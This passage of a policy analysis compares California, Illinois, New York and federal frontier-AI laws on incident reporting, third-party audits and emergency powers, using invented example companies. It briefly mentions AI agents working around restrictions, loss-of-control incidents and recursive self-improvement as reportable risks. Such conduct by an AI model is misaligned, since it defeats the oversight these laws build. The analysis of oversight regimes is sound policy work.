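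A duty to report loss of control only after someone is hurt gives officials little warning, but if developers had to report every agent that worked around a restriction, the Office of Emergency Services might receive hundreds of trivial reports and overlook the serious one. Singer and colleagues say that early choices about how to sort incident information, which companies to cover and how detailed frameworks should be will shape how California manages these risks for years. They also want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of them has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic, which the law regulates.

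### SB 813 and the designated assessors

StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) misleadingly calls the two September laws "new audit requirements". SB 813 states that nobody has to undergo an audit to develop or use AI in California.

The bill's final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires the Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs) by January 1, 2028. Applicants will describe their qualifications and propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency will consider their technical expertise and independence from the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation, for example after a false statement in an audit report or a lapse in cybersecurity.

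The assessed company may pay the IVO at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. Pellworth could agree to pay $400,000 whatever the IVO finds, but it couldn't offer a bonus for a favorable finding. It could still hire a different IVO the following year.

Earlier versions of the bill went further. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a June version in which a seven-member state commission would have written two standards, one for legal compliance and a more demanding one for systems that go well beyond it. The final law has no commission and doesn't require the agency to decide how safe a model should be. One IVO might therefore accept Pellworth's forty multiple-choice questions as a weapons test while another rejects them. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly summary of its methods, so officials can at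 least compare those methods.

The legal benefit of an audit also shrank. An early version gave companies a defence against claims for injury or property damage if their model had been certified. A later version gave them only a presumption that they had taken reasonable care, which the claimant could try to disprove. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This is fairer to people harmed by an audited model, because voluntary audits vary so much in quality, but it gives companies less reason to buy an audit.

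### AB 1405 and the register

From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. Both laws define this as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so an audit of whether they do should count. A laboratory that only measures how much a model knows about viruses probably wouldn't need to register.

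The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires auditors to list the laws they work under, their certifications and their standard procedures. The state publishes this information with a notice that it doesn't endorse the auditors. Auditors don't have to pass an examination, but a firm must assign people who together have the skills for the job.

Auditors may not assess their own work or have a financial or other interest that could impair their judgement, apart from reasonable pay for the audit. People who had significant responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before auditing it. New York's rule is stricter on this point, permanently barring anyone who helped develop a hiring tool from auditing it.

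California is more lenient about people moving from the auditor to the company. An individual may not seek or negotiate for a job with the company while working on its audit, but may do so the day after it ends. A March 2026 version, in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025), would have imposed a 12-month wait. That draft had to override California's general ban on contracts that stop people from working where they like, which may have made it harder to pass. Without the wait, an auditor who hopes to work at Pellworth has a reason to avoid offending it, even if nobody has mentioned a job.

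The report must describe the audit's scope, results and limitations, including any evidence the auditor couldn't get. It must also explain whether the company followed its own safety rules, as far as the audit covered them, and suggest corrections where appropriate. The auditor must give the report to the company and keep it for ten years, but doesn't have to publish it or send it to the state, so in Pellworth's case it would have been useful only to the company.

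Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct. The agency may investigate, remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to fix or contest the problem, and refer the case to the attorney general. The law itself sets no fine.

The law treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards as meeting its rules on independence and the contents of reports. The state accountancy board investigates complaints about them. This avoids giving accountants two sets of rules. But their professional standards were developed for company accounts, and a firm with excellent rules on conflicts of interest may have nobody who can judge a test of an AI model's weapons-related capabilities.

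Running the register may be expensive. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the bill. If 50 auditors registered and their fees had to cover the lower figure, each would pay $100,000 a year, a third of the price of the cheapest level 1 audit. Large accounting firms could easily afford that, but a small evaluator might decide not to register. The law lets the agency charge less than its full costs.

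### Why regulate auditors before requiring audits?

A government that requires audits from the start has to accept whatever auditors exist. New York City did this, and New York State's review later found potential problems. California will have time to settle its criteria and remove poor auditors before the law requires any company to hire one.

It may also learn which methods work. The Assembly committee quotes Anthropic as arguing in 2024 that it was not yet obvious what standards a testing regime should use, and that the way to find out was to build a prototype. By June 2026 the company had lost patience with gradual steps. Its chief executive wanted mandatory outside testing of models above a compute threshold, with the power to block their release. (The committee's chair, Bauer-Kahan, is also the author of AB 1405, so its enthusiasm for organised auditing is no surprise.)

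Voluntary schemes are also easier to pass. OpenAI supported both laws, Xinhua reports, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them. It feared that California would create its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, and that companies would face different rules in different places. SB 813 partly addresses these concerns by requiring the agency to align its criteria with existing standards and accept audits prepared for similar rules, but only "to the extent practicable".

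The obvious weakness of this order is that auditors have little reason to hire specialists and develop methods if companies can decline to be audited. The companies that volunteer will also tend to be those with the least to hide. Some demand for audits may come from outside California, since Illinois passed a law in July requiring yearly audits of major developers, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors.

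The schedule is also slow. On September 18, nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered agencies to speed up the work and to study mandatory verification, embedded auditors and emergency shutdown powers, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). Moses gives May 1, 2027 as the date for the IVO criteria, eight months before the statutory deadline.

### The stricter bills of December 2026

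On December 7, the first day of the new session, legislators introduced two bills that carry out the administration's recommendations and in places go beyond them, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sponsors both. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would rewrite SB 53:

| | SB 53, in force | AB 1, proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
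| "Large" developer | Revenue above $500 million | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| Outside assessment | None required | Evaluators assigned by the state to large developers |
| Emergency powers | None | Orders to suspend a model's training, use or release |

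Pellworth would become a large developer under a spending test, because the chip time for its flagship model alone costs $140 million. Spending is a better measure than revenue, since a company with rich investors and no customers can train a dangerous model. But hosting evaluators would take up a bigger share of Pellworth's staff and money than of Google's.

AB 1 would expressly cover incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face. A report filed within 24 hours could not explain much, because METR and Redwood Research had trouble analysing the break-in even in six days. An early report would mainly let officials ask questions and warn other companies while the attack was still going on.

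The state would assign the evaluators, so developers couldn't pick lenient ones, though evaluators might still become friends with a developer's staff after sharing an office with them for a year. Developers would also have to assess catastrophic risks before using a new model internally, since a check just before release would come too late to cover that stage.

The emergency powers are the most drastic part. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the Office of Emergency Services could order a company to stop training a model altogether. If Pellworth had to leave 32,000 chips idle, at $2 per chip per hour, it would lose about $1.5 million a day, so a mistaken order lasting ten days would cost it about $15 million. That is a large loss for one company, but far less than SB 53's $1 billion damage threshold for a catastrophe. To avoid such mistakes,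 the office would need people who can tell a real emergency from a false alarm.

SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, addresses the pace of AI research. Its supporters worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over building better AI. Developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among research, serving customers and reducing risk, and an independent party would verify the figures. The state could then cap the computing power used for research, delay the use of new models to automate that research, or require a minimum share for safety work.

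In a 30-day month, Pellworth's 32,000 chips provide about 23 million chip-hours. It might report 14 million for research, 8 million for customers and 1 million for reducing risk. An assessor could check the total against the number of chips fairly easily, but the categories are harder to check. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it both safer and more saleable, and a company under pressure to spend more on safety could reclassify such work as reducing risk.

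Another flaw of capping research's share of computing is that it would restrain a laboratory with few customers far more than a fast-growing business. If the cap were half, Pellworth could use 16,000 of its 32,000 chips for research. If it then rented another 32,000 chips to serve customers, it could use 32,000 for research. Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon supports AB 1 but is worried about these fractional caps. The bill also permits limits on the speed of progress, even absolute ones, which would avoid this problem but require officials to judge how fast is too fast.

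Mowshowitz endorses both bills, though he says the risk of clumsy enforcement would have put him off SB 27 a year earlier. He expects critics to call the bills regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the leading companies from competition, and replies that the leading companies are the ones the bills restrict. That argument is persuasive for OpenAI and Google but less so for a company like Pellworth, which would meet the same thresholds with much less money. Several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also welcomed the bills, speaking for themselves and not their employers.

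The bills may take effect too late to address the danger that concerns their supporters. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which sponsors both bills, has said that full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027. California laws usually take effect in the January after they pass, so the bills would start in 2028 at the earliest, unless two thirds of the legislature voted to treat them as urgent. Before then, Congress could also pass a federal law that overrides state rules on developing AI models.

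## Illinois's yearly audit of large developers

Illinois is the first US state to require large AI developers to hire outside auditors. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. Most of it follows California's SB 53, but the audit requirement is new. The bill passed with wide support from both parties, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

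### Who needs an audit, and when

The thresholds match California's: more than 10^26 FLOP of training compute and, for a large developer, revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Only large developers need an audit.

The audit duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first becomes a large developer, whichever is later. Suppose Pellworth's revenue rises to $600 million in 2027. It would become a large developer on January 1, 2028, and the duty would apply to it from March 31. The Act requires it to "retain" an auditor every year but sets no deadline for the auditor's report, so Pellworth's first report might not arrive until 2029.

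Most other duties begin on January 1, 2027. Large developers must file a yearly statement with the state's emergency management agency, naming their offices, main owners and three contacts. Failing to file, or to correct false information, costs $1,000 a day. Large developers must also share the cost of running the Act, which doesn't specify whether the shares are equal or depend on a company's size. If the agency spent $2 million a year and ten companies split it equally, each would pay $200,000.

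All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. But the definition of an incident is the same, so it's just as unclear whether a developer would have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

### What the audit covers

Law firms disagree about the audit's scope. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, and Cooley describe an audit of compliance with the whole Act. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill* describes a check on whether developers follow their own frameworks. DLA Piper, in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), and Wilson Sonsini read the audit as covering the part of the Act on frameworks.

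The statute supports DLA Piper and Wilson Sonsini. It requires an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this Section", and the clause is in section 10. That section does more than require developers to follow their frameworks, but several of the Act's duties are elsewhere:

| Duty of a large developer | Section | Audited? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework on ten required subjects and follow it | 10 | Yes |
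| Review the framework yearly and publish changes with reasons | 10 | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | 10 | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | 10 | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk or the framework | 10 | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | 15 | No |
| File the yearly statement and pay fees | 18 | No |
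| Protect whistleblowers | 20 | No |

Section 10 is explicit about what the auditor examines, but there is one argument for the wider reading. The Act lets developers comply by following an equivalent federal law only if that law requires audits of incident reporting as well as risk assessment. It seems odd to demand this of a federal law if Illinois's own audits leave incident reporting out, though that clause only describes which federal laws qualify.

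The audit can still cover some of the excluded duties if the company's framework includes them. The framework must describe how the company responds to critical safety incidents. If Pellworth commits in its framework to reporting these incidents within 72 hours, a late report violates the framework, and the auditor should examine it.

The audit checks whether a developer follows its own framework, not whether that framework is adequate, so Pellworth's forty multiple-choice questions would pass as long as the company used them as its framework describes.

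### The auditor's qualifications and access

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so a firm that earned far more from advising Pellworth than from auditing it might argue that it was still eligible. Illinois also has no register of auditors and no waiting period for people who move between an auditor and a developer.

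Auditors must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Read literally, this doesn't require any of those experts to work on the audit. Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", though there are no agreed standards yet for auditing AI safety frameworks.

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything it has published under the Act. It may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and make the auditor read documents on its premises to protect its secrets. The Act doesn't expressly mention interviews with staff or access to models, so an auditor who wanted either might have to negotiate for it.

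The report must cover the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. It must also list the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest, the methods and the kinds of information reviewed. The lead auditor signs it.

### What "substantially complied" leaves to the auditor

The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10 and describe any "material deviations" and the reasons for them. The Act defines neither term. If Pellworth keeps 39 of the 40 promises in its framework but breaks the one about the weapons test, an auditor who counts promises might still find substantial compliance. Another might consider that single failure serious enough to conclude otherwise.

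The first version of the clause left less room for this. It appeared on May 11, 2026 in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), and Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the bill's sponsor, filed a rewrite eight days later. The audit terms in that second amendment from the Illinois General Assembly became law:

| | May 11 version | May 19 version, now law |
|---|---|---|
| Audits begin | 2027 | 2028 |
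| Breaches the report must describe | Any the auditor identifies | Material ones |
| The auditor | A third party that follows best practices | Must also be competent and have no financial interest in the developer |
| What officials can see on request | The report, with only the redactions federal law requires | The report, with the developer's own redactions |
| Deadline for publication | None | 30 days after the developer receives the report |

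The rewrite improved the rules on auditors but weakened the reports. The reader of a favourable report can't tell whether the auditor found no breaches or found several and left them out as minor. There is a reasonable case for leaving out trivial breaches, because a list of two hundred late signatures could hide a serious breach, but the legislature could have prevented that by having auditors list every breach and mark the serious ones.

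### Who sees the full report

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. It may remove what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of material removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing the material itself. It must keep the full report for as long as it offers a frontier model, plus five years.

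DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. Officials can ask for access, but the developer may redact their copy on the same grounds as the public one, so they may see nothing more than the public does. The developer decides what to remove, and officials can't check its redactions against the original. The attorney general could probably demand the full text in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue, and the redacted text might contain the best one.

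The Act exempts unredacted reports held by officials from the state's public records law, so legislators foresaw that officials might sometimes have a full copy. The exemption protects developers from one risk of handing over the report, which weakens the case for withholding it from officials.

### What happens when a developer skips a test

Suppose a competitor announces a launch in June 2028, and Pellworth rushes out a new model without the weapons test its framework promises. Pellworth's transparency report must summarize the risk assessments it carried out. Claiming that the test took place would probably be a separate violation, but Pellworth leaves the test out of the report.

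In October the auditor asks for the signed test result for each model released that year and finds none for the June model. Managers say that the model was a modest update and that they expected the same result as before. The auditor judges the breach to be material, records their explanation and recommends that Pellworth's software block any release without a signed result.

Pellworth receives the report on November 1 and must publish it by December 1. It may redact the names of the viruses in the test. It has no valid ground for hiding that nobody ran the test, but if it redacts the whole paragraph for "public safety", the attorney general sees the same redacted version as the public.

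If the breach is visible, the attorney general can sue Pellworth for failing to follow its framework. The penalty depends on severity and can't exceed $1 million for a first violation or $3 million for each later one. With revenue of $600 million, Pellworth would face an EU limit of at least $18 million. The Act doesn't authorize an order to run the test or withdraw the model, which by then has been in use for nearly six months.

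If the auditor had accepted the managers' explanation, the report could have stated that Pellworth substantially complied and left out the missing test. Pellworth would still be liable, because the penalty clause covers any failure to comply with the framework and doesn't contain the word "substantially". But the attorney general would have to learn of the failure another way, such as from one of Pellworth's testers, since the Act protects employees who work on these risks and disclose violations.

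Pellworth could also have skipped the test legally by removing the promise from its framework before the release and publishing the change, with its reasons, within 30 days. An auditor could check that the company gave reasons, but could not reject them for being weak.

The penalty for skipping the audit is also at most $1 million for a first violation, roughly Brundage and colleagues' estimate of the price of a level 2 audit. A well-known developer would probably lose more from bad publicity. Cooley warns its clients that an audit report could become a "roadmap" for regulators and evidence in lawsuits. This risk gives companies a reason to fix problems early, but also to promise as little as possible in their frameworks.

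### New York's lost audit clause

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, included a yearly audit when Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in March 2025, before Illinois considered one. Illinois's first draft used much of the same wording, but New York's bill was stricter in two ways. It let the attorney general see the unredacted report, and it required developers to write their safety rules in enough detail for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether they had followed them. An auditor could have objected to Pellworth's promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" solely because it lacked that detail.

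A group of organisations opposed the bill that May. In a letter published as the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, they argued that yearly audits would be a barrier to new companies. The bill would not have applied to most start-ups, because it covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It would have covered Pellworth, but Pellworth could easily have afforded a level 1 audit.

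New York legislators removed the audit from their bill before they passed it. The version printed on June 9, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), omits both the audit and the earlier requirement for detailed safety rules. Governor Kathy Hochul therefore never had to decide on audits, but she weakened the bill in other ways. In December she proposed replacing its text with language almost identical to California's law, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). City & State (2025) reports that legislative leaders won some concessions before she signed it. The maximum fine still fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

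New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Fees from developers will pay for a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to enforce it, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

Gounardes tried again in May 2026 with the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), which would add yearly checks by a "third party verifier". An identical bill, the New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), followed in July. They differ from the Illinois law in several ways:

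| | Illinois law | New York bills |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches in the report | Material deviations | Any instance of noncompliance |
| Vague promises | Not mentioned | The verifier identifies where the framework needs more detail |
| Redactions in the developer's published documents | The developer must justify them | The verifier also checks whether they are lawful |
| What officials can see | The redacted report | The unredacted report, on request |
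| What the public sees | A summary and the redacted report | A summary written by the verifier |
| Who may do the work | Any competent firm with no financial interest in the developer | From 2029, only verifiers accredited by the state |

Officials in New York would learn more than officials in Illinois, but the public might learn less because the bills don't require anyone to publish the report itself. In the Pellworth example, the verifier would have to report the skipped test even if it seemed minor, and the attorney general could read the whole finding.

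Smith Moses lists both bills as still in committee, with no co-sponsors for the Senate version. The legislature's two-year session closes at the end of 2026, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

### Supporters and opponents

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Both had already let METR work inside the company, so a mandatory audit may change less for them than for some competitors. Safety advocates wanted an end to self-assessment. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project complained that AI companies "grade their own homework" (quoted by the blog anintent).

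Three technology trade groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, called the audits premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. The NYU Stern Center considers this argument weak because the industry has until 2028 to prepare, and because checking a company against its own promises doesn't require agreement on how safe a model should be. The second reason is convincing for clear promises but, as the center accepts, not for vague ones. The center suggests that the state agency publish non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate, which would also help clarify what "substantially complied" means.

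Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers. In July 2026 Wilson Sonsini found that the federal government had not challenged the California or New York laws, but thought Illinois's might be more open to challenge because it requires an audit. The accord the administration signed with six companies in September calls for outside auditors, so it doesn't object to audits as such. Its dispute with Illinois is mainly over whether a state may require them.

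Pritzker said at the signing that Congress and the president should have passed a similar law but had been "unwilling", according to the Daily Herald. If Congress passes one, perhaps with an audit clause like the FRONTIER Act's, Illinois could let developers comply with that law instead of the state's rules. A developer that chose this option and then broke the federal rules would also violate Illinois law.

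## The FRONTIER Act's three tiers of duty

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would stop states from enforcing their AI audit laws and replace them with federal duties. Illinois's law may be blocked this way before the first audit takes place. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026. It sorts developers into three tiers, and only those in the highest tier would need an outside judgement on whether their safeguards are good enough.

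### Four companies in three tiers

The lowest tier covers every frontier developer and uses the same 10^26 FLOP threshold as California and Illinois. A frontier developer becomes "large" if it had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. It becomes "very large" if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending. Each tier has all the duties of the tiers below it.

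Pellworth and three other invented companies have all trained models above 10^26 FLOP:

| Company | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pellworth | $330 million | $600 million | Frontier developer |
| Dunmere | $900 million | $2.5 billion | Large |
| Averline | $20 billion | $30 billion | Very large |
| Holtbrook | None | $12 billion | Frontier developer |

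Holtbrook is funded by investors and has no revenue. It has spent enough for the top tier, but both upper tiers require revenue as well as spending, so it has the same duties as Pellworth and needs no safety framework, audit or registration. It would become a large developer once its revenue passed $50 million, but no one would have to assess its safeguards until its revenue reached $5 billion.

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte) includes the argument that tying coverage to AI spending spares smaller innovators needless red tape. This is a good reason for a spending test, but it doesn't explain the revenue test, because a company that can spend $12 billion can afford an audit. California's AB 1 would use only a spending test, which avoids the problem.

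Investors do back secretive laboratories. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions SSI, which had about 320 words on its website and was worth $32 billion by the last figure its author had heard.

The bill counts the revenue of affiliates, so Holtbrook might move up a tier if it belonged to a profitable group. But the definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, it leaves out a parent company that owns a laboratory directly.

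### Reports, audits and registration

Frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. The report covers the model's intended uses, any restrictions, and the risk assessments the developer carried out under its safety framework. The bill doesn't require Pellworth or Holtbrook to have a framework, so either could truthfully report that it had made no such assessments. If Holtbrook used its models only for its own research, it would never have to publish a report.

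Holtbrook would still have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. If the incident threatened someone's life, Holtbrook would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. Unlike California's and Illinois's laws, the federal bill counts a loss of control even if nobody is hurt, so the break-in at Hugging Face would probably have been reportable. A company could dispute what "loss of control" means, because the bill doesn't define it.

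As a large developer, Dunmere must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must meet minimum requirements set by a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. These requirements could rule out promises as vague as Pellworth's to "consider appropriate safeguards". Dunmere must also send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.

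The yearly compliance audit uses much of Illinois's wording, including the test of whether a developer has "substantially complied", but auditors would have an express right of access to staff and systems as well as documents. Officials might also see more, but two clauses conflict. One gives the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything a developer publishes with redactions, while the other gives the Under Secretary access only to the redacted audit report. Congress would need to settle which applies.

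The government uses registration to identify large developers. Dunmere must name its offices, main owners and three contacts. It must also renew the entry every year and pay a fee. The Under Secretary publishes the list without the contact details.

Registration doesn't give officials notice of each training run. Dunmere could register in January and start three runs by December without telling anyone their size, location or start date, and Holtbrook wouldn't appear on the register at all. The rule proposed in 2024 would usually have given officials three to six months' warning of each run. Under the FRONTIER Act, they might first learn of a model from Dunmere's summary of internal risks, after the company's staff had begun using the model.

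### Who can become an IVO

Very large developers must hire an independent verification organization (IVO) to assess their safeguards continually, including those for models they use only internally. Every IVO needs a federal licence. An applicant submits a plan that sets out its tests and methods, how it will check that companies fix problems, and how it will keep up with new technology. The applicant must also describe the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors.

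The Under Secretary can grant a licence only if the applicant is independent of the AI industry and every part of its plan is adequate. This is stricter than California's voluntary IVO scheme, which lets each assessor decide the level of safety.

King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports licensing assessors because Congress can then avoid writing detailed technical standards into law. This is a strong argument, since methods for testing AI models change too quickly for legislators to keep up. But two licensed IVOs could weigh the same model's benefits and risks differently, and Averline could hire the more lenient one.

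The Under Secretary must write rules on conflicts of interest. IVOs would have to report where their money comes from and check their own staff and leaders for ties to the industry. The bill itself bans paying compliance auditors based on the result, but it has no such ban for IVOs, so the rules would have to add one. The market would also be small. If an IVO had two clients and one paid 70 percent of its income, losing that client could ruin it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, would report every year on whether IVOs remained independent.

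Assessments could take years to begin. If the bill became law on July 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late December. If the first IVO then got its licence in July 2028, Averline would have until July 2029 to hire one, and its first report might not arrive until early 2030. The duty would never start if no IVO qualified.

### What happens when an IVO finds a deficiency

An IVO reports at least every six months and sends each report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so Averline can't hold back a bad one. Suppose Averline's IVO decides that forty multiple-choice questions are an inadequate weapons test and recommends trials with novices. It sends the report on May 3:

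1. By May 17, Averline tells the IVO in writing what it has done or plans to do.
2. Within seven days of getting that answer, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those steps are enough.
3. By June 2, Averline sends the opinion and a summary of the findings to the Under Secretary, and publishes a redacted copy of the original report.

The Under Secretary and the attorney general can ask for the unredacted report, and the Under Secretary can review redactions that seem too broad. If a new discovery undermines an earlier finding, the IVO must send a further report within seven days.

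Averline might reply on May 17 that it will think about the trials next year. The IVO would call this inadequate, and the Under Secretary would know by June 2. But the bill doesn't directly require a company to carry out an IVO's recommendations. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, yet the list of violations that lead to fines doesn't mention those rules. The Under Secretary could order another assessment, which would probably reach the same conclusion.

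The government has stronger powers if the risk is imminent. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend work on the model. A poor result on a weapons test is unlikely to meet that standard, so officials could read for years that Averline's safeguards were inadequate without clear power to make it improve them.

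### Losing a licence, and protection from lawsuits

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if its plan was misleading, or if the IVO seriously departs from the plan, uses outdated methods, loses its independence or fails in its duties.

An IVO also loses its licence if a model it has verified turns out not to be acceptably safe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company failed to carry out. This gives IVOs a strong reason to look for faults. It may also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, which would make the serious ones harder to spot.

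Revocation matters all the more because victims could rarely sue an IVO. If an assessed model causes a catastrophe, a licensed IVO is immune unless its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury, and the victim must prove this by clear and convincing evidence. If Averline's model carried out a cyberattack that cost hospitals $2 billion but injured nobody, the hospitals couldn't sue the IVO even if it had knowingly hidden the danger. They could still sue Averline, because the bill gives developers no such immunity.

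There is a case for giving IVOs some protection from liability, because one catastrophe could bankrupt an IVO whose fee was a tiny fraction of the damage, and few firms would accept that risk. But a cap on damages would also have addressed this, while keeping careless IVOs liable for some of the damage. The bill forbids IVOs to lie in their reports but sets no fine for doing so.

### Fines and emergency orders

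Under the federal bill, most violations by developers carry a fine of up to $1 million, and each day of a violation counts separately. In Illinois, a company that skipped a promised weapons test risked at most $1 million for a first violation. If Dunmere skipped one under the federal bill and left the model in use for 150 days, the maximum fine could reach $150 million, provided a court agreed that the violation continued every day. A court could also order Dunmere to run the test. Failing to register would cost $10,000 a day.

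A drafting mistake may weaken the rule on records. Very large developers must keep each IVO report and the material behind it for five years. But the list of provisions that carry fines omits this requirement and includes the preceding provision, which lets state attorneys general ask for reports and which no developer could break. As written, Averline might avoid the daily fine for destroying the evidence behind an unfavourable report. Outsiders would have trouble finding out, since the bill exempts IVO reports held by the Under Secretary from federal freedom of information law.

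Emergency orders could apply to any frontier developer, including Holtbrook. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict or stop a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful offenders could go to prison for up to ten years.

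A mistaken order lasting 45 days would cost Pellworth about $69 million in idle chip time. The company could ask the Secretary for a quick hearing, but courts couldn't normally review the order until it became final.

In return, companies would get a fixed procedure. The government could use only these orders to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. LawAI, a group that studies AI law, argued in June that the government's action against Anthropic's Fable model showed the need for a transparent and legally sound process. The bill would provide one, though an administration could try to avoid it by giving a different reason for restricting a model.

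### Thresholds that can only rise

The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but may not lower them. This conflicts with the bill's instruction to account for better algorithms and set the thresholds so that they cover the developers who pose catastrophic risks. If better algorithms let a company match today's leading models with less than 10^26 FLOP, the Under Secretary couldn't lower the compute threshold to cover that company, even if tests showed its model was just as dangerous.

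Such a limit protects companies from an agency that wants to expand its authority, and many more models will exceed 10^26 anyway as budgets grow. But if the threshold became too high, only Congress could lower it. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate an individual model below its threshold.

### What changed since the June draft

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) was a discussion draft that the same two sponsors had released in June. It also dealt with workforce training, AI literacy and cybersecurity, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes. The FRONTIER Act takes up only the part on frontier models and changes much of it:

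| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tier | Above 10^26 FLOP, with revenue above $50 million in the previous year | Above 10^26 FLOP |
| Who needs an adequacy assessment | Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
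| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| State laws blocked | Those specifically regulating model development | Those on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting |
| Length of the bar | Three years | No end date |

Holtbrook would have had no duties as a frontier developer under the June draft, while the new bill would at least require it to report incidents. But fewer companies would need an adequacy assessment under the bill. A developer with $1 billion in yearly revenue would need only a compliance audit, whereas the draft would have required an adequacy assessment.

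The bar on state laws, which lawyers call preemption, was the most disputed part of the draft. Roll Call (2026) reported that the bar would have blocked a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on watermarks. LawAI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but said it should not pass in that form, partly because the bar was too broad.

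The new bar is narrower. California's law on training data would probably survive because it isn't about catastrophic risk. So would New York City's and Colorado's rules on hiring and lending tools, which concern how companies use AI. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the bill is meant to block. The bill's wording is less clear, because it bars states from imposing "new" obligations, and a state could argue that its existing ones aren't new.

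The bar would apply as soon as the bill became law, but the federal duties to have a framework and an audit would start a year later. If the bar covers existing laws, California could no longer make Averline follow its framework, and for a year no federal official could either. Congress could close this gap by delaying the bar until the federal duties begin.

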